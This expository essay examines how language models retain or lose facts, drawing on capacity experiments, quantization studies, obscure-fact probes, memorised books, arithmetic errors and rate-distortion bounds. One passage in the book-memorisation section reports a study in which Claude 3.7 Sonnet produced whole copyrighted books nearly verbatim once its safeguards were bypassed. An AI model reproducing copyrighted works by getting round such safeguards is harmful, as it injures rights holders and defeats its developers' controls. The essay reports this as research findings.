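Repetition matters because few facts appear 1,000 times in a training text. A stranger's birthday may appear once. Allen-Zhu and Li tested what happens when such one-off details surround more useful ones. One eighth of the training tokens described invented people whose facts appeared 100 times each. The rest described people drawn from a separate group of 100 million invented people, most of whom never appeared during training.

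The models learned almost nothing about the large group of people, but the extra text about them cut the models' capacity for the repeated facts to a twentieth. Even after 1,000 exposures to the repeated facts, the models stored less than they had after 100 exposures without the extra text. The variety of the extra text caused the harm, since the same amount of text about only 1,000 people did no damage. Adding a special token to the start of each passage containing the repeated facts reduced the loss from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. In real training text, a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose.

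A model can therefore lack a fact it had room for, because training presented the fact too few times or among too much other detail. This complicates Chiang's analogy, in which the server loses detail because its disk is too small. A larger model may reduce both kinds of loss. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), larger models have more capacity and also memorise a sentence after fewer presentations.

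### Taking bits out of a trained model

Quantization makes a trained model smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits, so it tests more directly what a model loses when it has less room. With 4 bits, for example, each weight is rounded to one of 16 values. Only the precision of the weights changes, not the training text or the questions. If errors come from lost detail, rounding should damage rare facts early and leave the model's prose fluent.

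Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models lost almost no knowledge capacity when they rounded the weights from 16 bits to 8. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. In principle, 2 bits of knowledge could fit in a 4-bit weight, but training had not stored the knowledge in a form that would survive the rounding.

Storing a released model's weights in fewer bits harms its reasoning at least as much as its recall of facts. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, tested the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on factual recall, applying knowledge and reasoning. They measured error as the negative logarithm of accuracy, after correcting accuracy for lucky guesses. According to the formula they fitted to the Qwen3 results, going from 8 bits to 4 increases this error score by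 48 per cent for recall and 73 per cent for reasoning. For Llama 3 the increases are nearly equal, at 91 and 95 per cent.

At 2 bits, all abilities collapsed in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In models with at least 4 billion, carefully chosen settings could restore recall but not reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up over the steps of a long argument, whereas recalling a fact takes one step. Their result shows that lower precision can damage reasoning as well as recall of facts.

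The compression account also predicts, more narrowly, that rare facts are lost more often than common ones. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this with 2,000 general-knowledge questions and four models. They roughly measured how widely known a fact was by counting how many of the other models could answer the question. After quantization, each model lost 43 to 51 per cent of its correct answers to questions that no other model could answer. On questions that all the others could answer, three models lost 6 to 9 per cent of their correct answers and the weakest lost 19 per cent. The difference remained among answers that a model had given with similar confidence.

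In this experiment, though, Sathyanarayanan and Xu mainly rounded the activations, the temporary numbers that a model computes while it runs, which left the weights unchanged. Random noise of the same size also destroyed mostly the less widely known answers. The result therefore shows that rare facts are easily disturbed, not that they are the first to be lost when storage runs short. When the researchers also rounded the weights of one model to 4 bits, its loss of accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 5.9 to 13.3 percentage points. As in Huang and colleagues' study, these scores do not separate invented answers from refusals.

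Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, rounded only the models' weights and found that the models lost detail but stayed fluent, as the compression account predicts. They asked 27 models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20 to 67 per cent fewer correct definitions than before rounding. These models usually lost much less of their ability to use the words in sentences. Rounding reduced performance more on the rare words than on 100 common words in all eight of the small models.

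One of these models, Granite-4.0-H-1B, had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After rounding, it replied that the word was not a recognised English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". It still wrote the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". (Using the word was the easier task, because the prompt supplied it.)

Most models with more than about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions, so the effect may be limited to small models. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wu and others in which compressing three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters did more damage to answers about popular subjects than to answers about obscure ones. Singh and colleagues see no conflict between the results, because that study used larger models and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of word frequency. Even so, it is unclear whether rare facts are the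 most fragile in larger models.

Reducing the precision of a model's weights damages its word-for-word memories more than its general ability, but many of those memories remain. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters kept about 95 per cent of its general ability at 4 bits per weight and could still reproduce more than 70 per cent of the passages it had memorised.

Quantization also causes errors about information that the model never had to store. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested models with prompts that repeatedly updated an item's value and then asked for the latest one. The models gave an outdated value in 21.5 per cent of trials with 16-bit weights and in 24.6 per cent with 4-bit weights. The right answer was always in the prompt, so some of a quantized model's errors must come from damage to the way it processes text, rather than from facts missing from its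 weights.

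## Which parts of the training text are kept and which are lost

A large language model's weights have room for only a small part of its training text. According to the compression account, the missing part is mostly rare detail. Pretraining favors common material because the loss is an average over every token in the text, not because of any explicit rule.

Designers of lossy formats usually design for a particular receiver, as the machine learning researcher Henry Conklin (2026) explains in *i am, myself, a lossy compression*. A JPEG encoder drops small shifts of colour that people barely see, and an MP3 encoder drops quiet sounds that louder ones would mask. Pretraining instead favours whatever lowers the average loss most for the model capacity it uses, whether or not users would miss what is dropped.

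### Why rare facts fall below a cutoff

Suppose a text mentions four unrelated facts 64, 16, 4 and 1 times, and a model has nine bits of capacity to divide among them. If the model has stored nothing about a fact, each mention takes 8 extra bits to encode. Suppose also that each bit of capacity used for a fact halves that number, to 4, then 2, and so on.

The first bit of capacity used for the most common fact saves 4 bits at each of its 64 mentions, or 256 bits in all, while the first bit used for the rarest fact saves only 4, because that fact is mentioned once. Each further bit used for the same fact saves less, so not all the capacity should go to the most common one. The best division is as follows.

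| Mentions of the fact | Capacity devoted to it | Extra bits per mention | Extra bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 bits | 0.25 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 bits | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 bit | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 8 | 8 |

The rarest fact gets no bits, and it would still get none if the capacity rose to 12 bits, because bits given to the other three facts save more up to that point. Repeating the whole text ten times wouldn't change the best division, because it would multiply every fact's mentions by ten.

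Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, analysed this problem for an endless list of facts. They asked how a model of limited capacity should divide it to minimise

sum over all facts of (share of mentions × extra bits per mention)

on the assumption that the extra bits for a fact fall exponentially as the model devotes more capacity to it. The answer depends on how unequal the shares are, and for that they turned to two regularities in language. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, so a few words are very common and a long tail of words is rare. According to Heaps' law, longer texts keep bringing in new words, but at a diminishing rate.

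Pan and colleagues assume that facts recur in text the way words do. In their syntax-knowledge model, each sentence combines a fact with a grammatical pattern. A new sentence usually repeats an earlier fact, and facts that have appeared more often are more likely to be repeated. Occasionally a sentence introduces a new fact, so the number of facts keeps growing with the text, while the grammar stays the same size.

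Experiments with web text suggest that the frequency of a fact falls roughly inversely with its rank raised to a power between 1.35 and 1.5. At 1.5, a text 1,000 times as long contains about 100 times as many different facts. The extra bits needed per sentence because the grammar is unknown then fall by a factor of about 1,000, but those needed because the facts are unknown fall by a factor of only about 10. These factors come from an upper limit that ignores slowly changing terms. A model should therefore become fluent long before it knows many of the facts.

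The theory also gives a cutoff for each model capacity. Facts below the cutoff get almost none of the capacity, while those above it get some and end up with similar total costs, like the three 16s in the table. Doubling the capacity moves the cutoff about twice as far down the ranking. However, this result describes the best possible model of a given capacity, which ordinary training might not find.

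To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, but mentioned some people far more often than others. The smallest models learned only about the people mentioned most often, and larger ones also learned about people mentioned less often. A model with 7.2 million parameters always gave false answers about facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the text. That cutoff is specific to this experiment, because it depends on the model's size and on what else the model has to store.

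When every invented person appeared equally often, the cutoff disappeared. The loss stayed almost flat as the models grew, then dropped sharply once they reached a critical size. This supports the lossy compression explanation, because when frequencies are equal, storing any one fact reduces the loss as much as storing any other.

The evidence from real text is less direct. Pan and colleagues trained models on educational web pages and tested them with PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known facts. Smaller models failed on the less popular facts, and larger models answered more of them. But the test used popularity as a stand-in for the number of mentions, so it shows the expected pattern but not the number of mentions below which models lose a fact.

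### Larger models know more obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes two studies from 2023 that found models struggle with rare facts. Kandpal and others found that, within one family of models, accuracy on these facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and others found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, even where looking up the answer worked.

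Bojie Li of Pine AI extended this work in April 2026 with *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li wrote 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't deduce, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened or the field in which an obscure computer scientist works. Li sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model can answer it but the second can't. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six can answer.

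Li then tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation between models (R² = 0.91). The design of the test probably explains part of this trend. The first five reference models range from 0.5 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, each a large multiple of the one before, so an average over the tiers tends to rise with the logarithm of size. The order in which models acquire facts is still informative, because models from 19 developers followed much the same trend.

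Newer models recalled facts no better than older models of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores at a fixed size on GPQA Diamond, a test that depends heavily on scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Better training methods evidently improve reasoning without letting models store many more unrelated facts. Extra thinking before an answer also did little for recall, raising scores by 2.3 points on average and giving no benefit in the most obscure tier.

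Li mainly wanted to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, but the test does this badly. Even in the revised version, the 90 per cent prediction band runs from about 0.31 to 3.2 times the estimate. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) flagged 131 questions in the first version, mostly because the name in them could refer to more than one person or place. They also found that the code did not score models the way Li's paper described. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

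In reply, Li said that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review, and that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version changes the scoring and leaves out 89 questions. The finding of no improvement over time is better supported, since it held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made.

A model can store some facts about a famous subject and lose others. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time on average but the right founding year only 47 per cent. For the most obscure, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages may name a well-known bridge while only a few give its opening date. Models also did worse on the founding years of towns than the towns' prominence would suggest, and better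 on those of academic journals. On this view, a model stores a fact only if the training text mentions that particular fact often enough, but Li measured prominence and did not count mentions in any training text.

Models differ in how often they fabricate an answer when they don't know the correct one. When the smaller models in Google's Gemma family didn't correctly answer a question from the three most obscure tiers, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97 per cent of the time and otherwise declined to answer. Anthropic's Claude models gave a wrong answer in about 11 per cent of such cases.

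Refusals can also make a model's score understate how many facts it has stored. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 per cent on the whole test, compared with 73 per cent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fifth tier, the newer model declined 85 per cent of the questions and the older one 15 per cent. A low score is therefore weak evidence that training failed to store a fact. Even when a model attempts a question and gets it wrong, the fact may still be in its weights.

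### Some books survive word for word

If a language model retains facts that appear often in its training text, it should also retain passages that appear often. Models can reproduce exact passages from some books, whereas nobody could find an exact quotation in the compressed copy of the web in Chiang's thought experiment.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly as printed. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least one in 1,000. Long exact matches are very unlikely by chance. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would produce all 50 only about once in 200 tries.

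As a check, Meta's Llama models were tested on books published after their training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. It could reproduce nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book from its opening words. But it had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books, and the researchers could recover less than 0.5 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

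Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of copying, but they don't always work. Ahmed (2026) tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes produced whole books nearly word for word when its safeguards were bypassed.

At about 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens compresses to 300,000 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, so the novel would use about a millionth of its capacity. If many pages quote or copy the novel, storing it can lower the loss on each of them.

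Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons for memorisation are not fully understood, but several of their results suggest that repetition is one. The copy of *1984* in the collection includes an editor's foreword and an appendix. Llama 3.1 had memorised the novel but not these additions, which presumably appear in far fewer places. Microsoft's Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and it could reproduce only well-known quotations from a book of essays it had not seen, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Morris and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation because their models stopped reproducing training passages when the training set was large and free of duplicates.

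Which books a model memorises depends on more than its capacity. With a stricter threshold of one in 100, the researchers could recover 91 per cent of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but only 25 per cent from the original Llama with 65 billion. The two models are almost the same size, so most of the difference must come from their training.

A language model can retain one novel almost completely and next to nothing of another. This makes the comparison with a blurry JPEG misleading, because a heavily compressed photograph is poor more or less everywhere. A user who gets a perfect quotation from *1984* can't conclude that the model will quote a less famous book accurately.

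### A blurred copy or frozen concentrate

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2023) also disagreed with Chiang, arguing in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* that ChatGPT involves a different kind of compression. A JPEG decoder is meant to restore one particular picture, but a chatbot asked to explain a topic doesn't need to restore the Wikipedia article about it, because many other articles would do just as well. Fortnow compared training to making orange juice concentrate. In his comparison, training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and the chatbot adds new randomness to produce similar writing.

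The Kolmogorov structure function makes this comparison precise. Instead of the shortest program that prints a text, we look for a short program that describes a whole set of texts, of which the real one is a typical member. The description then has two parts:

length of the program + log2(number of texts in the set) ≈ Kolmogorov complexity of the text

The program contains the regularities, and the second part identifies which member of the set the author happened to write. In Fortnow's account, an ideal chatbot has the program and picks a member of the set at random.

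Suppose a biography of a woman takes 4,000 bits to describe. A program of 500 bits describes the set of all good biographies of her, and another 3,500 bits pick out the one that somebody wrote. If the program leaves out her year of birth, and 32 years are equally plausible, the program shrinks to 495 bits and the set becomes 32 times as large, so picking out the real biography takes 3,505 bits. The total is still 4,000 bits, but a biography picked at random from the larger set gives the wrong year 31 times out of 32.

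Fortnow's argument therefore works for wording but not for facts. If only one page gives the year, nothing in the training text marks it as different in kind from the choice of a verb, because both appear once and help to predict nothing else. Storing the year saves bits only when other pages repeat it. Pan and colleagues, who base their theory on the same function, accordingly group facts that exceed a model's capacity with random variation in wording. Both go in the second part of the description, which corresponds to the correction bits that a chatbot never receives.

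Fortnow does expect errors, because no program can find the ideal description in general and a practical chatbot also has to run quickly, so it will sometimes describe the wrong set. One reader replied under the post that Chiang's "original picture" could be the knowledge in the text rather than its exact words, in which case ChatGPT does try to restore it. The two comparisons then differ mainly in what the original is.

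*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives some evidence that models fill gaps by making up new answers. When two models from different companies both answered an obscure question wrongly, they almost never gave the same wrong answer. Pairs that appeared to share underlying weights agreed on 30 to 55 per cent or more of such questions. If a wrong answer were just a distorted version of text from a web page, we might expect separately trained models to agree more often. The evidence is weak, though, because the companies' training texts also differ.

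### Measuring compression inside a model

Conklin's essay accompanies *Learning is Forgetting*, a paper that Conklin and seven colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They studied compression in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text, by measuring how much information about the text so far these numbers preserve and how much of that information helps predict what comes next.

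The measurement uses a theory called the information bottleneck, which Tishby and others proposed in 2000. It builds on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. Call the text so far X, the text that follows Y and the representation Z. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

where I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another. The first term is the cost of keeping information about the past. The second is the benefit of being able to predict the future, and β sets how much that benefit is worth. If β is close to zero, the best choice is to represent every text in the same way. As β grows, it pays to keep everything that helps with prediction.

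In the sentence fragment "It was raining, so the man in the grey coat opened his", the rain helps to predict "umbrella" but the colour of the coat doesn't, so a good representation at this point keeps the rain and drops the colour.

A model computes its representation Z from the preceding text X alone, so the information Z contains about the following text Y, written I(Y;Z), can equal but never exceed the information it contains about X, written I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues take equality as the bound and divide I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z). A representation with 10 bits about the preceding text and 8 about the following text would score 0.8. They note that the true limit for a given kind of text can be stricter than this bound, so a model that scores below 1 might already be doing as well as possible.

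The two quantities are hard to measure in real text because measuring how much a representation depends on its context requires many examples of the same context, and most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore group contexts by n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. If only the last two tokens count, "yesterday the cat sat" and "a very old cat sat" belong to the same group. They use n-grams of one to four tokens and shorten the text that follows in the same way. Beyond four tokens, the examples become too sparse and the calculation too large.

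The researchers used this method to track OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published copies saved during training. The version with 7 billion parameters first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the preceding text and approached the bound. The version with 1 billion parameters also gained information about the following text at first, but then drifted slowly away from the bound. Finished models from several families ended up close to the bound and to one another.

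Across 47 models, those with a higher ratio tended to score better on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions (correlation 0.52). The amount of predictive information alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08). Models tended to do better when they kept less irrelevant information alongside the predictive information.

Researchers already disagreed about the two phases. Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted them in 2015, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported them in 2017 in small networks that recognised handwritten digits. In 2019, Saxe and others showed that the compression phase can depend on the function each artificial neuron applies to its input. Goldfeld and others found that year that a network can generalise to new examples without compressing. *Learning is Forgetting* extends the evidence to language models, but a correlation between compression and test scores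 doesn't show that compression causes good performance.

These results also provide little evidence about which facts a model has lost. They concern temporary representations of the text a model is processing, while facts are stored in the weights. Groups of one to four tokens are also too coarse to show whether a model connects the right date with the right person. The study shows that pretraining makes a model discard information that doesn't help prediction. The evidence that this makes it lose rare facts comes from tests of recall, such as those by Pan and colleagues.

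### What arithmetic reveals about compression

Some details do not need to be stored because a rule can reproduce them. Chiang argued in 2023 that a program that understood arithmetic could compress a text full of sums better than one that stored the sums, so ChatGPT's failures at arithmetic suggested that it had not learned the rules.

There are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, so a table of their sums would take more than 8 million bits at about 10 bits per answer. A program that adds the digits column by column and carries the ones would take only a few thousand bits, and it would also work for longer numbers.

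Early models looked as if they relied on stored examples when adding, though their errors could also have come from following the right procedure unreliably. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model got every two-digit addition right and 80 per cent of three-digit ones after seeing a few worked examples. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent with four digits and 9 per cent with five. We would expect this pattern from a model that had stored common sums, because any particular long sum is much rarer in text. A model that followed the right procedure unreliably would also do worse on longer sums, because they give it more chances to make a mistake.

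Errors on much longer sums help distinguish these explanations. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, but the errors were largely systematic. Two kinds of slip explained 88 per cent of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63 per cent by GPT-5 and 92 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

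In one kind of error, the model shifted one number a few places before adding. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it receives long numbers as tokens of three digits each. In the other kind, the model carried incorrectly where a column added up to 9 or 10. In 47 + 43, the last column makes 10, and failing to carry the 1 gives 80. These carrying errors appeared largely independent of one another. If a model made an error in one of every 100 such columns, it would complete a sum with 20 of them without a carrying error about 82 per cent of the time.

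The models got most digits of the 100-digit sums right and tended to slip at particular steps, although no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of all such sums. A blurred table of sums would not produce mistakes like these. The models seem to have learned something like the procedure for addition but to carry it out unreliably. Bie and colleagues are more cautious, and describe the behaviour as neither strictly human-like nor a simple chain of basic operations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program for the sum and made few errors, mostly by not using the program or by miscopying its result.

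Models can also now do far more than arithmetic. Bie and colleagues write that by February 2026, models from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international mathematics competitions, and mathematicians were using AI to prove new lemmas and solve open problems. A new proof can't be a degraded copy of a page in the training text, because no page contained it. Chiang's premise that general rules save space is still correct, but his evidence that models had failed to learn them is out of date.

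## The least error that a memory too small must make

A stranger's birthday, unlike the answer to a sum, cannot be worked out from a rule, so a model has to store it. If the weights have too little room for all such facts, the model must get some of them wrong. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon began in 1948 and developed fully in 1959, gives the smallest error any storage method could achieve.

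### What half a bit can store

In rate-distortion theory, the rate is the number of bits an encoder keeps per item, and the distortion is the average error when the decoder restores the item. If the items are facts, the distortion can be the share the decoder restores incorrectly.

*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) begins with pairs of fair coin tosses. The encoder may keep only one bit for each pair, or half a bit per toss. It can record the first toss and drop the second, and the decoder can then give the first result for both. The second result is wrong half the time, so a quarter of all results are wrong. No code that handles each pair separately does better. An encoder that handles a very long run of tosses together can reduce the error to 11 per cent at the same half bit per toss.

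This is surprising because the tosses are independent. Cover and Thomas (1991) prove the general result in *Rate Distortion Theory* by giving the encoder and the decoder the same huge list of random sequences. The encoder finds a sequence that agrees well enough with the real one and stores only its position in the list. Each stored bit then helps a little in reconstructing all the tosses, instead of recording a particular one.

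The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which a distortion of D is possible. For a fact with K equally likely answers, it is

R(D) = log2 K − h(D) − D log2(K − 1)

where h(D) = D log2(1/D) + (1 − D) log2(1/(1 − D)). This h is the binary entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record whether something with probability D has happened. The formula holds up to D = 1 − 1/K, the error rate of pure guessing, where the rate falls to zero.

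We can explain each term by counting. Take 1,000 facts with ten possible answers each, and allow 100 of them to come back wrong.

- The term log2 K is the cost of an exact answer. Here it is 3.32 bits, or 3,322 bits for the whole list.
- The term h(D) is the saving from not recording which answers are wrong. There are roughly 2^469 ways to choose 100 places out of 1,000, so this saves about 469 bits.
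- The term D log2(K − 1) is the saving from not recording what the right answers in those places are. Each could be any of nine others, which makes 9^100 combinations and saves another 317 bits.

One stored list can therefore stand for about 2^786 possible true lists, and the encoder needs 2,536 bits instead of 3,322. Accepting errors in a tenth of the facts reduces the memory needed by almost a quarter.

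### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

Wang and colleagues use this function in what they call the coverage-compression bound. They imagine N possible questions, each with K possible answers, and pick every right answer at random. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions and keeps B bits of memory. It then has to answer a question drawn at random from all N. Its expected error E satisfies

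E ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where δ(r) is the rate-distortion function read backwards, the lowest error possible at r bits per fact. The part before the plus sign is the error on facts that the learner saw but stored too coarsely. The part after it is the error on facts that the learner never saw.

The proof takes five steps.

1. A memory of B bits has at most 2^B states, so it can hold at most B bits of information about the M answers.
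2. The learner works out its replies from this memory, and no calculation can add information about the answers. The replies therefore also contain at most B bits, an average of B/M per fact.
3. Replies with an error rate of D must contain at least R(D) bits per fact. R(D) therefore cannot exceed B/M, and the error on seen facts cannot fall below δ(B/M).
4. The answers that the learner never saw are unrelated to anything in its memory, so it gets them right with a probability of only 1/K.
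5. A random question is one of the M seen ones with probability M/N, so the total error is the average of the two error rates, weighted by these shares.

Codes like Cover and Thomas's random lists come arbitrarily close to the bound as the number of facts grows. With few facts they fall short of it, as the code for pairs of tosses does.

Suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the learner has 160 bits of memory, enough to store 48 answers exactly. Wang and colleagues calculated the lowest possible errors.

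| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5% | 88.8% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As the number of seen facts rises from 50 to 500, the error on them rises from about 1 to 65 per cent, but the total error falls slightly, from 0.891 to 0.875. The total falls because the learner does better than chance on ten times as many facts, although it knows each one less well. With 50 seen facts, it gets about 49 of them right and correctly guesses 495 of the other 4,950, for a total of 544 right answers. With 500, it gets only about 173 of them right and correctly guesses 450 of the other 4,500, for a total of 623.

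Extra memory helps only with the facts that the learner has seen. If it has seen 1,000 facts, increasing its memory from 640 to 2,560 bits reduces the error on them from 53 to 10 per cent, but the total error falls only from 83 to 74 per cent. Even with unlimited memory, the total error would be 72 per cent, because the learner would still be guessing on 4,000 questions. This is a problem for the strong form of the compression account, according to which a system makes things up only if it has lost information.

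### Storing a few facts exactly

A learner with selective memory stores some of the facts it has seen and guesses on the rest. It can always ignore an extra fact, so seeing more facts can never make its best choice worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that limited memory alone would lead to diminishing returns from more data, not a decline.

The simplest selective memory would store 48 answers exactly, and its total error would stay at 0.891 however many facts the learner saw. Spreading the same 160 bits over 500 facts lowers the error to 0.875, and spreading them over all 5,000 lowers it to 0.831. Exact storage does worse because the last bits used on a fact prevent far fewer errors than the first fraction of a bit.

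This comparison is for facts that all matter equally. When some matter more than others, it can be best to store nothing about the rest. Cover and Thomas describe the standard case for independent quantities with different variances, known as reverse water-filling. The best encoder ignores every quantity whose variance is below a certain level and reduces the error of all the others to that level. The division of nine bits among four facts in the previous section follows the same pattern. An ideal learner therefore concentrates on famous facts both because its memory is small and because those facts are mentioned and asked about more often.

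Real training may not divide memory in the best way. Morris and colleagues found that once a training set exceeds a model's capacity, the model divides what it memorises equally among the items. This resembles the spreading strategy, but a few bits about each item are useful only if they help the model answer correctly.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, show that models recall fewer facts than their capacity allows whenever the training facts contain more information than the model can hold. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others. Ye and colleagues therefore removed part of the training data, using only the training loss to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts from a Wikipedia collection pruned this way as it did with standard training, matching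 a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full collection. So removing facts from the training text can increase the number that a real model memorises, which could never happen with an ideal learner.

### Facts that follow from other facts

The bound counts independent facts, but one fact can answer many questions. Someone who knows a woman's year of birth can work out how old she was in any year. Wang and colleagues model this by letting each stored fact answer c questions through rules the learner already has. M stored facts then cover a share cM/N of the questions instead of M/N, with the same number of bits per fact.

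If each fact answers ten questions, 500 facts cover all 5,000 questions. With 160 bits of memory, the lowest possible total error is then 65.3 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when every question needs its own fact. Memory still limits accuracy, since the error on the stored facts is also 65.3 per cent, but each fact recalled correctly now gives ten right answers.

In this calculation, the rules take up no memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the memory they need. It divides the information that a model holds about its training data into three parts: the rules, the facts that no rule can supply, and a record of which examples were in the training set. All three share the same limited memory, so a model that uses more of it for rules has less left for facts.

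Xu and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters, on invented networks in which two basic facts and a rule yield a third fact. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They kept the number of training facts the same but varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. For each model, they set a confidence threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted how many false versions of the basic facts also passed.

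Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false facts than models of the same size with fewer rules, though larger models had less trouble. Adding more derived facts to the training set didn't always help, and the smaller models usually did best with a moderate share of them. So structure saves the most memory when many facts follow from a few rules.

### Teaching random digits to language models

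Wang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real models. They invented names and gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, so that guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time. They trained an adapter on between 512 and 28,672 of these facts. Each fact appeared in two sentences, and they repeated the whole set eight or ten times during training.

The researchers varied the adapter's rank as a stand-in for memory size, since doubling the rank doubles the number of trainable parameters. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, gave the wrong digit when the researchers asked directly about facts from its training.

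| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

The error grows with the number of facts and shrinks with the size of the adapter, as the bound predicts. At rank 16, the error also rose with the number of facts in three other models. With 8,192 facts, it was 29 per cent for Qwen3-32B, 33 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 43 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

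The DeepSeek model was also tested on reworded questions and on names that were not in its training set. After training on 2,048 facts, it got 5 per cent of direct questions wrong, 20 per cent of paraphrased questions and 24 per cent of questions that expressed the link between name and digit differently. With 8,192 facts, these error rates rose to 33, 57 and 63 per cent. On unseen names, the error rate stayed at about 90 per cent throughout. The experiment therefore distinguishes facts the model never saw from facts it saw but recalled poorly. But lost information cannot explain many of the extra errors on paraphrased questions, because the model could give the right digit when asked directly.

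Shared facts reduced the error too. With 8,192 questions, the error was 45 per cent when each question had its own random digit and 9 per cent when every ten depended on one base fact. But the reduction was smaller than the theory suggests. With 28,672 questions and only 2,868 base facts, the error was 56 per cent, higher than the 45 per cent for 8,192 independent facts. Learning the derived answers evidently added to the error, as we would expect from Xu and colleagues' analysis.

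These results fit the direction of the bound, but the adapters had probably not reached their capacity. A rank-4 adapter on the layers of Qwen3-8B that Wang and colleagues trained has about 3 million parameters. Storing all 28,672 digits exactly takes about 95,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per parameter. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a much smaller adapter on attention layers stored at least 1.35 bits per parameter. Wang and colleagues' adapters must also learn to tell the names apart, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

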